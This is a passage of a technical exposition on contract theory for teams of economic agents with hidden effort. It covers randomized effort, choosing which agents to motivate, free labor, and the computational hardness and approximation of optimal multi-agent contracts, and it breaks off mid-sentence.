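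If partner 1 always worked, an output slightly below 2 could be either partner's fault. But when partner 1 is idle, output falls below 1 only if partner 2 has slacked, because partner 1's effort can't be negative. Partner 1's idleness therefore acts as a random inspection that catches partner 2 slacking with probability ε.

Partner 2 expects 1 − ε/2 from working, which is the whole surplus. A fixed payment to partner 1 could divide it more evenly. Partner 2 would get at most 5/4 − εk by easing off to an effort of about 1/2, so working is better if k is at least 1/2 + 1/(4ε).

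| Probability that partner 1 idles (ε) | Expected surplus | Sufficient penalty (k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 25.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 250.5 |

Nobody pays the penalty in equilibrium, but partner 2 must be able to pay it for the threat to work. Each tenfold cut in the lost surplus requires a penalty roughly ten times as large, which soon far exceeds the output of 2. The partners cannot achieve full efficiency, because an ε of zero would mean no inspections. There is also no best ε, because the partners always gain by choosing a smaller one, until the penalty exceeds what partner 2 owns.

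A partnership without fines can still gain from this method. If partner 1 idles about 29% of the time, k can be zero, so partner 2 gets nothing when output is below 1. For outputs above about 3.7, partner 1's share must also be capped at the whole output. The surplus is then about 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best pure-strategy equilibrium. The weakness is that partner 1 has no positive reason to idle at exactly this rate.

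Miller found that partnerships of at least three can avoid large penalties if one partner can see what another does. The observer reports whether the observed partner worked before anyone knows the output. If the observer reports that they didn't work, the observed partner loses their pay. If the observer reports that they did, but output still misses the target, the contract punishes the partners whom the observer couldn't see. The observer's own pay gives them no reason to lie. Full efficiency is then possible with a balanced budget and no fines.

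Legros and Matthews use randomization in these partnerships to reveal who shirked, whereas a principal who randomizes hopes to make incentives cheaper. Randomization can help these partnerships even when the agents are complements, although a principal never gains from mixing in that case.

In an example based on one of Legros's, two partners can each work at a cost of 1 or shirk. Output is 0 if neither works, 1 if one does and 2.5 if both do, so their efforts are complements. The surplus is largest, at 0.5, when both work. If one then shirks, output falls by 1.5, and so does the total of the two shares. But to deter both partners from shirking, each share would have to fall by at least 1, or 2 in total. Every pure equilibrium therefore has a surplus of zero.

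Now let partner 2 shirk 1% of the time while partner 1 always works. The partners agree on these shares:

| Output | Partner 1 receives | Partner 2 receives |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | −49.5 | 49.5 |

Partner 2 nets zero whether working or shirking, and so is willing to randomize. Partner 1 would gain 0.5 by shirking when partner 2 works, but would lose 49.5 on the rare occasions when partner 2 shirks too, and this risk is just enough to deter partner 1 from shirking. The expected surplus is 0.495, nearly all of the 0.5 available. It depends on that fine, because if neither partner can pay one, no equilibrium, pure or mixed, leaves them any surplus.

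## Setting the pay and choosing whom to motivate

A principal who owns the project and can't fine anyone must decide which agents should work and what share of the reward to promise each. Setting the shares is easier, so suppose for now that the principal has already chosen a set S of agents who should definitely work.

### The cheapest shares for a given team

An agent works only if their share times their marginal contribution covers their cost, so for each agent i in S

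α_i ≥ c_i / [f(S) − f(S without i)].

The principal gains nothing by promising more than this minimum, and agents outside S shirk for a share of zero. The cheapest contract therefore gives each member of S exactly the minimum and everyone else nothing. The principal's profit is then

g(S) = f(S) · (1 − Σ c_i / [f(S) − f(S without i)]),

where the sum runs over the agents in S. The formula covers any team in which each member adds something to the reward.

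At these shares, each member of S does equally well by working or shirking. A worker's expected pay minus cost therefore equals α_i f(S without i), the amount that worker would collect by shirking. Economists call this surplus a rent. It is zero if the reward would fall to zero without the worker, and large if the worker's colleagues would probably succeed anyway.

For the running example, the formula gives the profits of 179 and 180 found earlier:

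| Who works | Share for each worker | Expected reward | Expected pay, total | Profit g(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One agent | 1/180 | 180 | 1 | 179 |
| Both agents | 1/20 | 200 | 20 | 180 |

The second agent adds 20 to the reward at an effort cost of 1, but profit rises by only 1 because total pay rises by 19. The second agent receives 10 of that increase, and the other 9 goes to the first agent, whose pay rises from 1 to 10 for the same work. When the first agent worked alone, shirking would have reduced the reward by 180. With a second agent working, it reduces the reward by only 20, so the first agent needs a share nine times as large. If the second agent added 19 instead of 20, profit would fall to about 178, and the principal would do better with one agent.

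### Why a larger team can earn less

Feldman's survey has an example in which the larger team loses money outright. Two agents each have a cost of 0.25, and the expected reward is 0 if nobody works, 0.5 if one agent does and 0.75 if both do. This reward function is never negative, never falls when an agent joins, and has substitutes. The profit function g has none of the same regularity:

- With one worker, the share is 0.25/0.5 = 1/2 and the profit is 0.25.
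- With two workers, each adds 0.25 to the other's work, so each needs a share of 0.25/0.25 = 1. The principal would have to pay out twice the reward, and the profit is −0.75.

Welfare is 0.25 in both cases because the second agent adds exactly as much as the effort costs. The teams differ only in rents, which are 0 for one agent and 0.5 each for two. Feldman also points out that when f is XOS, g can even fail to be subadditive. A principal searching for the most profitable team therefore can't rely on the regularity of the reward function, and the search can be computationally hard with many agents.

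### How the best team changes with the value of success

If a project can only succeed or fail, f(S) is the value of success, v, times the probability of success, t(S). The bonus that agent i needs on success is c_i divided by the agent's marginal effect on that probability, so it doesn't depend on v. Nor does the team's expected wage bill, Q(S), which is t(S) times the sum of the bonuses. The profit from team S is therefore

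t(S) · v − Q(S),

a straight line in v with slope t(S). At each v, the principal wants the team whose line is highest.

Babaioff and colleagues use this to prove a monotonicity lemma. As v rises, the principal's profit, the best team's probability of success and its expected wage bill never fall. Profit can't fall because none of the lines slopes downward. To prove the other two claims, suppose S₁ is best at v₁ and S₂ is best at a lower value v₂.

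1. At v₁, t(S₁)v₁ − Q(S₁) is at least t(S₂)v₁ − Q(S₂).
2. At v₂, t(S₂)v₂ − Q(S₂) is at least t(S₁)v₂ − Q(S₁).
3. Adding the two inequalities gives [t(S₁) − t(S₂)] · (v₁ − v₂) ≥ 0, so S₁ is at least as likely to succeed as S₂.
4. If S₁ also had a smaller wage bill than S₂, it would have been the better choice at v₂. So its wage bill is at least as large.

The lemma doesn't imply that agents who work at a low v also work at a higher one. In an example from the 2012 paper, three agents each have a cost of 1. Agent 1 alone succeeds with probability 0.95. Agents 2 and 3 each succeed with probability 0.01 alone, but together they succeed with probability 0.99. Agents 1 and 3 together succeed with probability 0.9901. Replacing agent 2 with agent 1 always makes success more likely. When v is 20, the principal motivates only agent 1 and earns 18. When v is 200, the principal does best by motivating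 agents 2 and 3, and earns about 196. Motivating agent 1 alone would earn 189, and motivating agents 1 and 3 would earn about 172.

Agent 3's pay explains this. Working with agent 1, agent 3 adds only 0.04 to the probability of success and needs a bonus of about 25. Working with agent 2, agent 3 adds 0.98 and needs a bonus of about 1.02. Agent 1 returns, replacing agent 2, only when v exceeds about 237,000.

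With observable effort and equal costs, a principal never picks the less productive of two agents while leaving out the more productive one. With hidden effort, Babaioff and colleagues need a second condition to guarantee this. Every other agent must also contribute more alongside the more productive agent than alongside the less productive one. Both conditions hold in an AND project whose agents have equal costs but different abilities. The principal can then rank the agents by δ_i/γ_i, the factor by which agent i's work raises the chance that their own subtask succeeds. The best team always consists of the highest-ranked agents, so with n agents the principal has only n + 1 teams to compare, counting the empty team.

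### All at once or one at a time

Complements and substitutes lead to opposite hiring patterns. The table shows three identical agents, each with a cost of 1. Each agent's subtask succeeds with probability 1/4 if the agent shirks and 3/4 if the agent works.

| Agents who work | AND: probability of success | AND: bonus each | AND: expected wage bill | OR: probability of success | OR: bonus each | OR: expected wage bill |
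|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/64 | – | 0 | 37/64 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3/64 | 32 | 1.5 | 55/64 | 3.56 | 3.06 |
| 2 | 9/64 | 10.67 | 3 | 61/64 | 10.67 | 20.33 |
| 3 | 27/64 | 3.56 | 4.5 | 63/64 | 32 | 94.5 |

In the AND project, the principal motivates nobody until v reaches about 11.1, and all three agents above that. At the switch, the principal earns 0.17 by motivating either nobody or all three, but would lose 0.98 by motivating one agent and 1.44 by motivating two. Every AND project with identical agents has a single jump like this, from motivating nobody to motivating everyone.

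As the table shows, each extra worker triples the probability of success, so each addition raises it by more than the last. The wage bill grows by the same 1.5 each time, because the bonus falls as the chance of paying it rises. In general, each worker's expected pay is cδ/(δ − γ), whatever the size of the team. If adding one worker is profitable, adding the next is even more profitable, so the best team is either nobody or everybody.

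In the OR project, the principal motivates one agent when v passes 10.9, a second at about 184 and the third at about 2,373. If effort were observable, these thresholds would be 3.6, 10.7 and 32. The third agent is so expensive to motivate because the other two also need a raise. The third agent's expected pay is 31.5, and each of the other two expects 21.3 more than before, while the probability of success rises by only 2/64. In every OR project with identical agents, the principal adds them one at a time in this way as v rises.

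For other projects with identical agents, let Q_k be the expected wage bill for k workers. Going from k − 1 workers to k becomes profitable when v exceeds

(Q_k − Q_(k−1)) / (t_k − t_(k−1)).

The team grows one agent at a time exactly when these thresholds rise with k. It jumps from nobody to everybody exactly when each partial team's share of the full team's wage bill is larger than its share of the full team's gain in the probability of success.

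Complements alone don't guarantee the jump. Suppose two agents with costs of 1 succeed with probability 0 if neither works, 0.4 if one does and 0.9 if both do. The second worker adds more than the first, but motivating both raises the expected wage bill from 1 to 3.6. The principal therefore motivates one agent when v is between 2.5 and 5.2, and both only when v is higher. Babaioff and colleagues show that a stronger condition is enough, namely that an agent's marginal contribution, as a fraction of the team's probability of success, does not shrink as more of the others work. In this example, that fraction falls from 1 to 0.56.

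They suggest looking for these patterns in real firms. When team members' efforts are strong complements, a small change in a project's value could take the team from idle to fully staffed, whereas a team whose efforts are substitutes should grow and shrink gradually.

### Majorities, parallel paths and the number of switches

A majority project, which succeeds if most of its subtasks do, combines the two patterns. Suppose there are three agents, and each subtask succeeds with probability 0.9 if its agent works and 0.1 otherwise. One agent working alone achieves little, so the principal motivates nobody until v reaches 3.2, then motivates two agents at once and adds the third at v = 123. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, luck matters more, and the principal adds the agents one at a time, at v = 48.6, 57.2 and 100.4.

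Babaioff and colleagues saw the same thing in simulations with five agents. They conjectured that the first jump never takes the team past half its members, rounded up, and that the remaining agents then join one at a time. Jain and Parkes (2011), in *Combinatorial agency of threshold functions*, confirmed the conjecture and extended the analysis to projects that need any given number of successful subtasks.

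Networks can also combine AND and OR. In an AND-of-ORs project, a packet must pass several stages, each with the same number of interchangeable routers. The principal can treat each stage as a separate OR project whose value is v times the probability that the other stages succeed. If all agents are identical, the best contract motivates the same number in every stage. In an OR-of-ANDs project, the packet can take any of several separate paths, and every router on a path must forward it. Babaioff and colleagues conjectured in 2006 that the principal should motivate whole paths, one after another, but proved this only for two paths of two routers each.

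As v rises, the best team can change at most n times if the agents are identical. The limit is also n when effort is observable and costs are equal, because the principal only ever wants the most productive team of each size. When effort is hidden and agents play different roles, the number of changes can grow exponentially with n.

The 2006 construction starts from many teams of the same size k, any two of which differ by at least two members. Each team S gets its own small number ε. The team succeeds with probability 1/2 − ε, and each member's marginal contribution is ε. A team with a smaller ε is more likely to succeed but more expensive to motivate, since each bonus is c/ε. The profit is

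(1/2 − ε)(v − kc/ε),

which is largest when ε² = kc/(2v). As v rises, the best ε falls, and the principal moves through the whole list of teams. Such a list can contain on the order of 2^n/(n√n) teams. That project is artificial, but the 2012 paper reports that even an OR project can have exponentially many switches if its agents differ.

### When free labor costs the principal money

An agent whom the principal doesn't motivate may still succeed at their subtask by luck, without effort or pay. *Free-Riding and Free-Labor in Combinatorial Agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan, 2009) calls this free labor and shows that the principal can profit by discarding it.

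In the example, two agents work on an OR project. Effort costs each agent 1 and raises their subtask's probability of success from 0.2 to 0.8. The principal motivates one agent and can either leave the other idle or remove them, in which case their subtask certainly fails.

| | Other agent stays idle | Principal removes other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success if the first agent works | 0.84 | 0.80 |
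| Probability of success if the first agent shirks | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| First agent's marginal contribution | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Bonus needed | 2.08 | 1.67 |
| Profit when v = 4 | 1.61 | 1.87 |

The idle agent's luck helps more when the first agent shirks than when they work, so it makes shirking more attractive. Removing the idle agent makes success slightly less likely but cuts the bonus by a fifth. By the payment formula, removal is best when v is between about 3.03 and 10.42. Above 10.42, the lost chance of success is worth more than the saving in pay. The paper puts the upper end at 118.75, but that is where motivating both agents becomes better than motivating one and leaving the other idle.

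Removing the idle colleague works only if the first agent can see that it has happened and that the principal can't reverse it. Once the agent has accepted the bonus of 1.67, the principal would like to bring the colleague back, because the project would then succeed with probability 0.84 for the same bonus. But an agent who expects this will shirk, because working gains him only 0.48 × 1.67 = 0.8, less than the effort cost of 1. If the principal can't keep the colleague from contributing, for example because the router is already on the network, the principal has to pay the bonus of 2.08 or motivate someone else as well.

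Babaioff and colleagues define the price of free labor as the largest ratio, over all v, of the principal's best profit when it can discard free labor to its best profit when it can't. In this example the ratio peaks at 1.21, at a v of about 3.65. With observable effort the price is always 1, since extra success without extra pay can only help. It is also 1 when agents are complements, because one agent's contribution then makes the others' work matter more and their bonuses smaller.

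Among projects built from independent subtasks, only AND projects are safe from harm by free labor whatever the probabilities. Any other rule for combining subtasks contains an OR, meaning that for some pair of subtasks, the others can turn out so that success in either one is enough. In a majority of three, for instance, once one subtask has succeeded, the project needs only one of the other two. For any rule containing an OR, some choice of probabilities makes free labor harmful.

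The same effect matters when deciding how to divide up work. Suppose a product has two stages and a firm has two workers for each. The firm can form two teams that each cover both stages, or pool the workers so that either success at stage one combines with either success at stage two. Pooling makes success more likely for any given effort, but separate teams can still earn the firm more. With probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, costs of 1 and v = 110, separate teams earn it 75.6, with all four workers exerting effort. The pooled arrangement earns at most 74.1, with one worker exerting effort at each stage.

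By the payment formula, separate teams are better when v is between about 5.4 and 12.9 or between about 101 and 231. In a network, pooling amounts to adding a free, perfectly reliable link between two parallel paths. Babaioff and colleagues compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

### Common errors in setting pay

Several plausible pay rules fail in the running example. In each case below, the principal expects both agents to work.

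| Pay rule | Shares | Profit expected | Who works | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base pay on the average contribution, 100 each | 1/100 each | 196 | One agent | 176.4 |
| Base pay on what each agent would add alone | 1/180 each | 197.8 | One agent | 178 |
| Make expected pay equal the cost of effort | 1/200 each | 198 | Nobody | 0 |
| Add a second agent without raising the first one's share | 1/180 and 1/20 | 188.9 | Second agent only | 170 |

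All four rules give at least one agent less than the 1/20 share needed to make effort worthwhile when the other works. With shares of 1/100, for instance, a second worker would gain 0.2 from an effort that costs 1. The principal ends up with one worker and also pays the agent who shirks, so she earns less under each rule than the 179 from a contract with one agent.

With complements, basing pay on what each agent would add alone is too generous instead. In the two-agent AND project from the opening section, that rule gives a bonus of 8 each, when 8/3 is enough if both work. At v = 12 the principal would lose 2.25 instead of earning 3.75. (The larger bonus does make it less likely that both agents settle on shirking.)

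Errors in choosing the team can be just as expensive. Adding an agent whenever the extra reward exceeds the cost of effort can reduce profit. If success in the running example were worth 100, the second agent would add 9.9 to the reward for an effort that costs 1, but profit would fall from 87.9 to 78.8. Adding agents one at a time and stopping when profit falls can also fail. In the two-agent AND project at v = 8, profit is 0.5 with no workers, 0 with one and 1.5 with both, so a principal who followed this rule would motivate neither agent.

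## Finding a good contract for a large team

A principal with two or three agents can calculate the profit from every possible team and pick the best. With n agents there are 2^n possible teams, which is about a billion for 30 agents and a billion billion for 60. If the agents are identical, only the size of the team matters, so the principal has n + 1 cases to compare. If the agents differ, the principal needs a method that finds a good team without checking most of the possible teams.

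Computer scientists call a method efficient, or polynomial-time, if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Even a project that is easy to describe may have no efficient method. Babaioff and colleagues' ranking rule finds the best team for an AND project when costs are equal, but Emek and Feldman proved in 2012 that finding the best team is hard for OR projects whose agents differ.

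### Value queries and demand queries

A full table of the reward function f would have 2^n entries, too many to write down for a large team. Researchers therefore assume that an algorithm can only ask questions about f, of two kinds:

- A value query takes a team S and returns f(S).
- A demand query takes a price p_i for each agent and returns a team that maximizes f(S) minus the prices of its members.

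In the running example, the reward is 180 with one agent and 200 with both. At a price of 10 per agent, the reward minus prices is 170 with one agent and 180 with both, so the demand query returns both. At a price of 30 per agent, it is 150 with one agent and 140 with both, so the query returns one agent.

The principal uses these prices only to search for a team, and nobody pays them. If the prices equal the agents' costs, the query returns the team with the highest welfare, so a principal who can observe effort needs just one demand query. With hidden effort, the principal wants the team with the highest profit g(S) and doesn't know which prices would make the query return it.

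Demand queries are more powerful than value queries. An algorithm can compute f(S) from a modest number of demand queries, but for many reward functions it can't efficiently answer a demand query using value queries. Access to demand queries is also a stronger assumption. A firm might answer a value query by simulating or testing one team, but answering a demand query requires solving an optimization problem over all teams.

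Since finding the best team is usually too hard, most results are about approximation. A contract is a γ-approximation if γ times its profit is at least the profit of the best pure contract. A 2-approximation algorithm therefore guarantees at least half the best pure profit on every project it covers, and may do much better on most of them.

An approximation scheme is stronger, because the principal can choose any error ε and get at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best profit. A polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) is efficient for each fixed ε, but its running time might grow like n^(1/ε), which is n^100 for an error of 1%. A fully polynomial scheme (FPTAS) runs in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε.

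### Additive rewards

If rewards are additive, agent i always adds the same amount, w_i, and so needs a fixed share t_i = c_i/w_i. The profit from a team is

(1 − Σt_i) · Σw_i.

In *Multi-Agent Contracts* (2022), Dütting, Ezra and colleagues proved that even this is NP-hard to maximize exactly. An efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield efficient algorithms for thousands of other problems for which no one has found one, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

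The difficulty already appears in a special case. Suppose the w_i add up to 1 and each agent's cost is w_i². Each share t_i then equals w_i, so a team with total reward x earns x(1 − x). This is largest, at 1/4, when x is 1/2. Finding the best team therefore determines whether some of the w_i add up to exactly 1/2, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

Little profit is at stake here, though. A team with a reward of 0.45 earns 0.2475, which is 99% of the maximum. Dütting and colleagues' FPTAS takes advantage of this by rounding the rewards:

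1. Guess b, the largest w_i in the best team, and discard every agent who adds more than b. There are at most n possible values of b, so the algorithm tries them all.
2. Round each remaining w_i down to a multiple of εb/n.
3. For each possible rounded total, find the team that reaches it with the smallest sum of shares.
4. Calculate the true profit of each of these teams and keep the best.

Step 3 uses dynamic programming, which builds the answer one agent at a time. The cheapest team that reaches a total x using the first j agents either leaves out agent j or includes them. If it includes them, the other members must be the cheapest team that reaches the rest of x using the first j − 1 agents. The algorithm records the cheaper option for every total, so it never has to list every possible team.

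Rounding loses less than εb/n per agent, and so less than εb for the whole team. Since the best team's reward is at least b, the loss is at most a fraction ε of that reward. The team that the algorithm finds also needs a total share no larger than the best team's. For 60 agents and an error of 1%, the calculation takes about 1.3 billion simple steps, while there are about a billion billion possible teams.

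### How prices lead to a good team

When agents are substitutes, the share each one needs depends on who else works, so the algorithm can't add up fixed shares. For submodular and XOS rewards, Dütting and colleagues search with demand queries instead.

If prices equal costs, the query can return a team that leaves the principal with nothing. Suppose each of 100 agents adds 0.01 to the reward at a cost of 0.0001. Welfare is highest when everyone works, so the query returns all 100. But each agent needs 1% of the reward to be willing to work, so together they take all of it. The principal does best with 50 agents, who produce a reward of 0.5 and take half, leaving the principal 0.25.

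The algorithm uses higher prices, based on the square roots of the costs. Let S* be the best team. Suppose for now that the principal knows f(S*) but not S*, and that no single agent accounts for much of the reward.

1. **The goal.** Look for a team S in which each worker's marginal contribution m_i is at least √(2c_i f(S)). Each worker's share, c_i/m_i, is then at most m_i/(2f(S)). For submodular and XOS rewards, the marginal contributions add up to at most f(S), so the shares add up to at most 1/2 and the principal keeps at least half of the reward.
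2. **The prices.** Set each price at ½√(c_i f(S*)). In the best team, the shares add up to at most 1 and the marginal contributions to at most f(S*). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square roots of the team's costs then add up to at most √f(S*), so its prices add up to at most half of f(S*).
3. **The query.** Ask for the best team T at these prices. S* would leave at least f(S*)/2 after prices, so T's reward is at least that much. Each member of T also adds at least their own price, since otherwise dropping them would leave more.
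4. **The trimming.** T's reward may be far larger than f(S*), and the contribution required in step 1 rises with the reward. The algorithm therefore removes agents until the reward is at most f(S*)/32. If agents are substitutes, each removal can only raise the others' marginal contributions. With XOS rewards they can fall, but there is an order of removal and a stopping point that leave every remaining agent with at least half of their original contribution.

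Half of the price is ¼√(c_i f(S*)) = √(2c_i · f(S*)/32), so the trimmed team meets the goal in step 1. Its reward is at least f(S*)/64, and the principal keeps at least half of that.

The principal doesn't know f(S*), so the algorithm tries a series of guesses, each a fixed multiple of the one before. It also checks how much the principal would earn by hiring each agent alone, because a profitable team can include at most one agent who would need more than half of the reward even when working alone. The algorithm gives a 258-approximation.

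A guarantee of 1/258 is less than 0.4% of the best profit. In the example with 100 agents, the algorithm trims the team to about three agents, for a profit of about 0.03. *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* (Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani, 2026) does much better for submodular rewards with a similar method, which sets prices at √(c_i x), trims the team until its reward is close to x/2, and tries many values of x. In the example, an x just under 1 gives prices just under 0.01, so the query returns everyone, and trimming leaves almost 50 agents, which is close to the best team.

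The new algorithm finds a contract guaranteed to earn at least 30% of the best profit, an approximation factor of about 3.29. With value queries alone, the factor is about 6.13, compared with 642.7 for the earlier algorithm.

No efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best profit for all submodular rewards. Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger (2023), in *On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts*, proved that guaranteeing 70% of the best profit is NP-hard with value queries alone. Dütting and colleagues later ruled out a PTAS even with both value and demand queries. In their construction, a fifth of the agents form a hidden group that the principal should motivate. They made this group cheap to motivate rather than unusually productive, because demand queries are good at finding teams with high rewards. Finding enough of the group's members takes exponentially many queries.

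Demand queries matter more for XOS rewards. Ezra and colleagues showed that no algorithm using only a polynomial number of value queries can guarantee an approximation factor that grows more slowly than n^(1/6).

### Substitutes with more structure

In many projects with substitutes, rewards satisfy a stronger condition than submodularity, called gross substitutes, which comes from the theory of markets. Rewards satisfy this condition if a greedy search correctly answers every demand query. The search repeatedly adds the agent whose additional contribution minus their price is largest, and stops when no remaining agent would contribute more than their price. The search uses only value queries, so these are enough.

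Feldman and colleagues proved in the same 2026 paper that this regularity is not enough for a PTAS, unless every problem in NP has an efficient algorithm (P = NP). Their hard case is a project in which each working agent can fill one job, and the reward is the value of the best assignment of agents to jobs. If one agent shirks, the best new assignment may move a second agent into the empty job, a third into the second's job, and so on. An agent's marginal contribution, and so the share they need, can therefore depend on the whole team.

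The problem is easier when agents belong to departments and each department can use only a limited number of them, so that its reward is the sum of its best few agents' contributions. A best team then needs no redundant agents, and without them rewards are additive. The earlier dynamic program gives an FPTAS here if it also counts the agents chosen from the current department. For weighted matroid rank functions, which allow more general rules about who is redundant, Feldman and colleagues found a PTAS and proved that no FPTAS exists.

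### Subadditive rewards and complements

For subadditive rewards, the bound on the price of unaccountability implies that the principal can earn at least 1/n of the best profit simply by motivating the best single agent. Dütting and colleagues showed that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor smaller than the order of √n, even for some functions that are within a constant factor of a submodular one. Ezra, Feldman and colleagues (2026) matched this limit in *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* with an algorithm that achieves a factor of order √n.

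Good contracts are even harder to find when agents' efforts are complements, despite the easier case of AND projects. *On Supermodular Contracts and Dense Subgraphs* (Deo-Campo Vuong et al., 2023) studies projects in which the reward comes from pairs of agents who are linked in a network and both work. A worker's marginal contribution depends on how many of the agents they are linked to also work, so the principal wants a tightly connected team, which is hard to find in a large network. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm guarantees any constant fraction of the best profit, even if every agent has the same cost. If effort were observable, the problem would be easy, because efficient algorithms can answer demand queries for supermodular rewards.

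The same paper shows that, for these equal-cost networks, an efficient algorithm can still get within any fixed *amount* of the best profit when the maximum reward is set to 1. The failure to guarantee a constant fraction of the best profit therefore matters most when even the best contract earns very little.

The same is true of a result by Feldman and colleagues about "ultra" rewards, which relax gross substitutes to allow some complementarity. In their example, a team is profitable only if it consists of one particular half of the agents plus one more. With 60 agents there are about 10^17 possible halves, and each value query rules out little more than one of them. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction of the best profit that shrinks exponentially with the number of agents. But for 60 agents, the best profit is only about 0.04% of the value of success, so a principal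 who gave up searching would lose almost nothing.

### Agents with many possible actions

An engineer on a project can write tests, review code or fix old faults, in any combination. In the many-action model, each agent chooses any subset of their own actions, each with its own cost, and the reward depends on all the chosen actions together. The principal still promises each agent a single share of the reward.

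This breaks the trimming step. Dütting and colleagues give an example with submodular rewards in which agent 1 has a cheap action, costing 0.1, and a better one, costing 0.24. Agent 2 has one action with almost no cost. The expected rewards are:

| Agent 1's action | Agent 2 shirks | Agent 2 works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/4 |
| Cheap | 7/16 | 9/16 |
| Better | 3/4 | 1 |

With a share of 0.32, agent 1 is willing to take the better action if agent 2 works. If the principal drops agent 2, agent 1 earns nothing after costs from the better action and 0.04 from the lower-cost one, so agent 1 switches. When agents could only work or shirk, dropping one agent never discouraged another whose effort was a substitute.

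Dütting and colleagues still found a constant-factor algorithm for submodular rewards, using both kinds of query. The algorithm looks for a set of actions from which no agent would gain by *dropping* some of their own, rather than for an equilibrium. This property still holds if actions are removed from the set. The algorithm finds such a set under a contract whose shares add up to at most 1/4, then slightly more than doubles every share. Any equilibrium of the new contract has at least half the reward of the original set, and the principal keeps about half of the equilibrium reward. A separate calculation covers projects in which one agent accounts for most of the reward.

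*Equal-Pay Contracts* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2026) proves that no constant-factor approximation is possible for XOS rewards with many actions. The difficulty is that a demand query ignores which agent controls each action. Suppose two agents each have two actions, and each action adds 1/4 to the reward at a cost of 1/8. A share of 1/2 motivates one agent to take both of their actions, which gives the principal a profit of 1/4. One action from each agent would produce the same reward at the same total cost, so a demand query treats the two pairs of actions as equivalent, but each agent would need a share of 1/2, which would leave the principal nothing.

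The same paper shows that for gross substitutes with many actions, it is NP-hard to guarantee even 70% of the best profit, which rules out a polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS). These limits hold whether or not the principal must pay everyone equally.

A budget can make the problem much harder. Suppose the principal can promise agents at most a fraction B of the reward in total, perhaps because investors own the rest. If agents can only work or shirk, constant-factor algorithms still exist for submodular and XOS rewards. But Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues proved in *One Action Too Many* that for submodular rewards, giving one agent one extra action rules out any finite approximation factor, for every B strictly between 0 and 1.

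In the paper's construction, one special agent can take a good action, take a bad one or shirk, and the project is worth almost nothing without the good action. The budget is too small to motivate the good action unless one particular half of the other agents also works. There are exponentially many possible halves, and no efficient series of queries finds the right one. With gross substitutes, an agent never does less because others do less, and the paper gives a constant-factor approximation algorithm for any budget. For additive rewards, it gives an FPTAS.

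All of these hardness proofs use many agents. Ezra and colleagues asked whether small teams are easier when agents have many actions, and found that two agents are often enough to make the problem hard. They look at critical contracts, meaning the smallest shares that support a given equilibrium. A principal who wants the best contract has to search among the critical contracts, of which there may be very many, and then find the best equilibrium of each one. Any of these tasks can be the obstacle:

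- With supermodular rewards, two agents can have exponentially many critical contracts. Unless P = NP, no efficient deterministic algorithm guarantees any finite factor, even though finding the best equilibrium of a given contract is easy.
- With weighted matroid rank functions, a small team has few critical contracts, but choosing the best equilibrium is hard.
- With some gross-substitutes rewards, there are few critical contracts and choosing an equilibrium is easy, but finding the critical contracts takes too many queries.

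Two agents who can only work or shirk pose no such problem, because the principal has just four teams to compare.

### Finding the best mixed contract

When agents randomize, the principal chooses each agent's probability of working instead of choosing which agents work. Babaioff and colleagues showed in 2010 that the main hardness results for pure contracts also hold for mixed ones. For a general reward function, finding the best mixed contract can take exponentially many value queries. For networks in which each link belongs to a different agent, the problem is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions to a typical NP-hard problem. Even calculating the probability that a packet crosses such a network is #P-hard.

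They left open whether an algorithm could find the best mixed contract from a full table of f in time polynomial in the size of the table. For pure contracts this is easy, since the algorithm can calculate g(S) for every team in the table. For mixed contracts, each probability can take any value from 0 to 1, and each agent's payment depends on everyone else's probability. The 2026 papers on complexity don't settle the question, because they are about finding the best *pure* equilibrium.

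The algorithms for submodular and XOS rewards also approximate the best mixed contract, because mixing can raise profit by at most a constant factor. But a principal can't use them to determine whether mixing is worthwhile. In the running example, the gain from mixing is at most 10%, far less than the error that a 3.29-approximation allows.

The table gives the best guarantees for pure contracts without a budget when both kinds of query are available. The limits on approximation for gross substitutes and supermodular rewards assume that P ≠ NP.

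| Rewards | Agents work or shirk | Agents have many actions |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | FPTAS; exact optimum NP-hard | FPTAS; exact optimum NP-hard |
| Gross substitutes | Factor of about 3.29; no PTAS | Constant factor; no PTAS |
| Submodular | Factor of about 3.29; no PTAS | Constant factor; no PTAS |
| XOS | Factor of 258; no PTAS | Factor of order √n; no constant factor |
| Subadditive | Factor of order √n, and no better | Factor of order √n, and no better |
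| Supermodular | No constant factor | No finite factor for deterministic algorithms, even with two agents |

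## Deciding whether agents should randomize

The approximation algorithms are too coarse to detect a gain of a few percent from randomized effort. But for a small team, a principal can calculate the gain directly, starting with the pay that makes an agent willing to randomize.

### The pay that makes an agent indifferent

As the opening section explained, an agent randomizes only if working and shirking give the same expected payoff. The agent's share must therefore be exactly

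α_i = c_i / (agent i's expected marginal contribution).

This is the formula for the smallest share in a pure contract, with an expected marginal contribution in place of a definite one. The expectation averages over the groups of colleagues who might be working. Babaioff and colleagues point out that the required pay must then lie between the lowest and the highest pay the agent would need if it were certain which colleagues were working. In the running example, the share is between 1/180 and 1/20.

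The formula for an agent's share doesn't include q_i, the agent's own probability of working. If an agent works less often, their share stays the same, but the shares that colleagues need can change. A principal who motivates only one agent therefore has no reason to let that agent randomize, because the same share would get the agent to work with certainty. Randomizing can only benefit the principal if it makes another agent cheaper to motivate.

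### Solving the running example

Suppose both agents work with the same probability q. An agent's work adds 20 if the other agent works and 180 if the other shirks, so the expected marginal contribution is 20q + 180(1 − q) = 180 − 160q. The expected reward is 360q − 160q², and the principal's profit is

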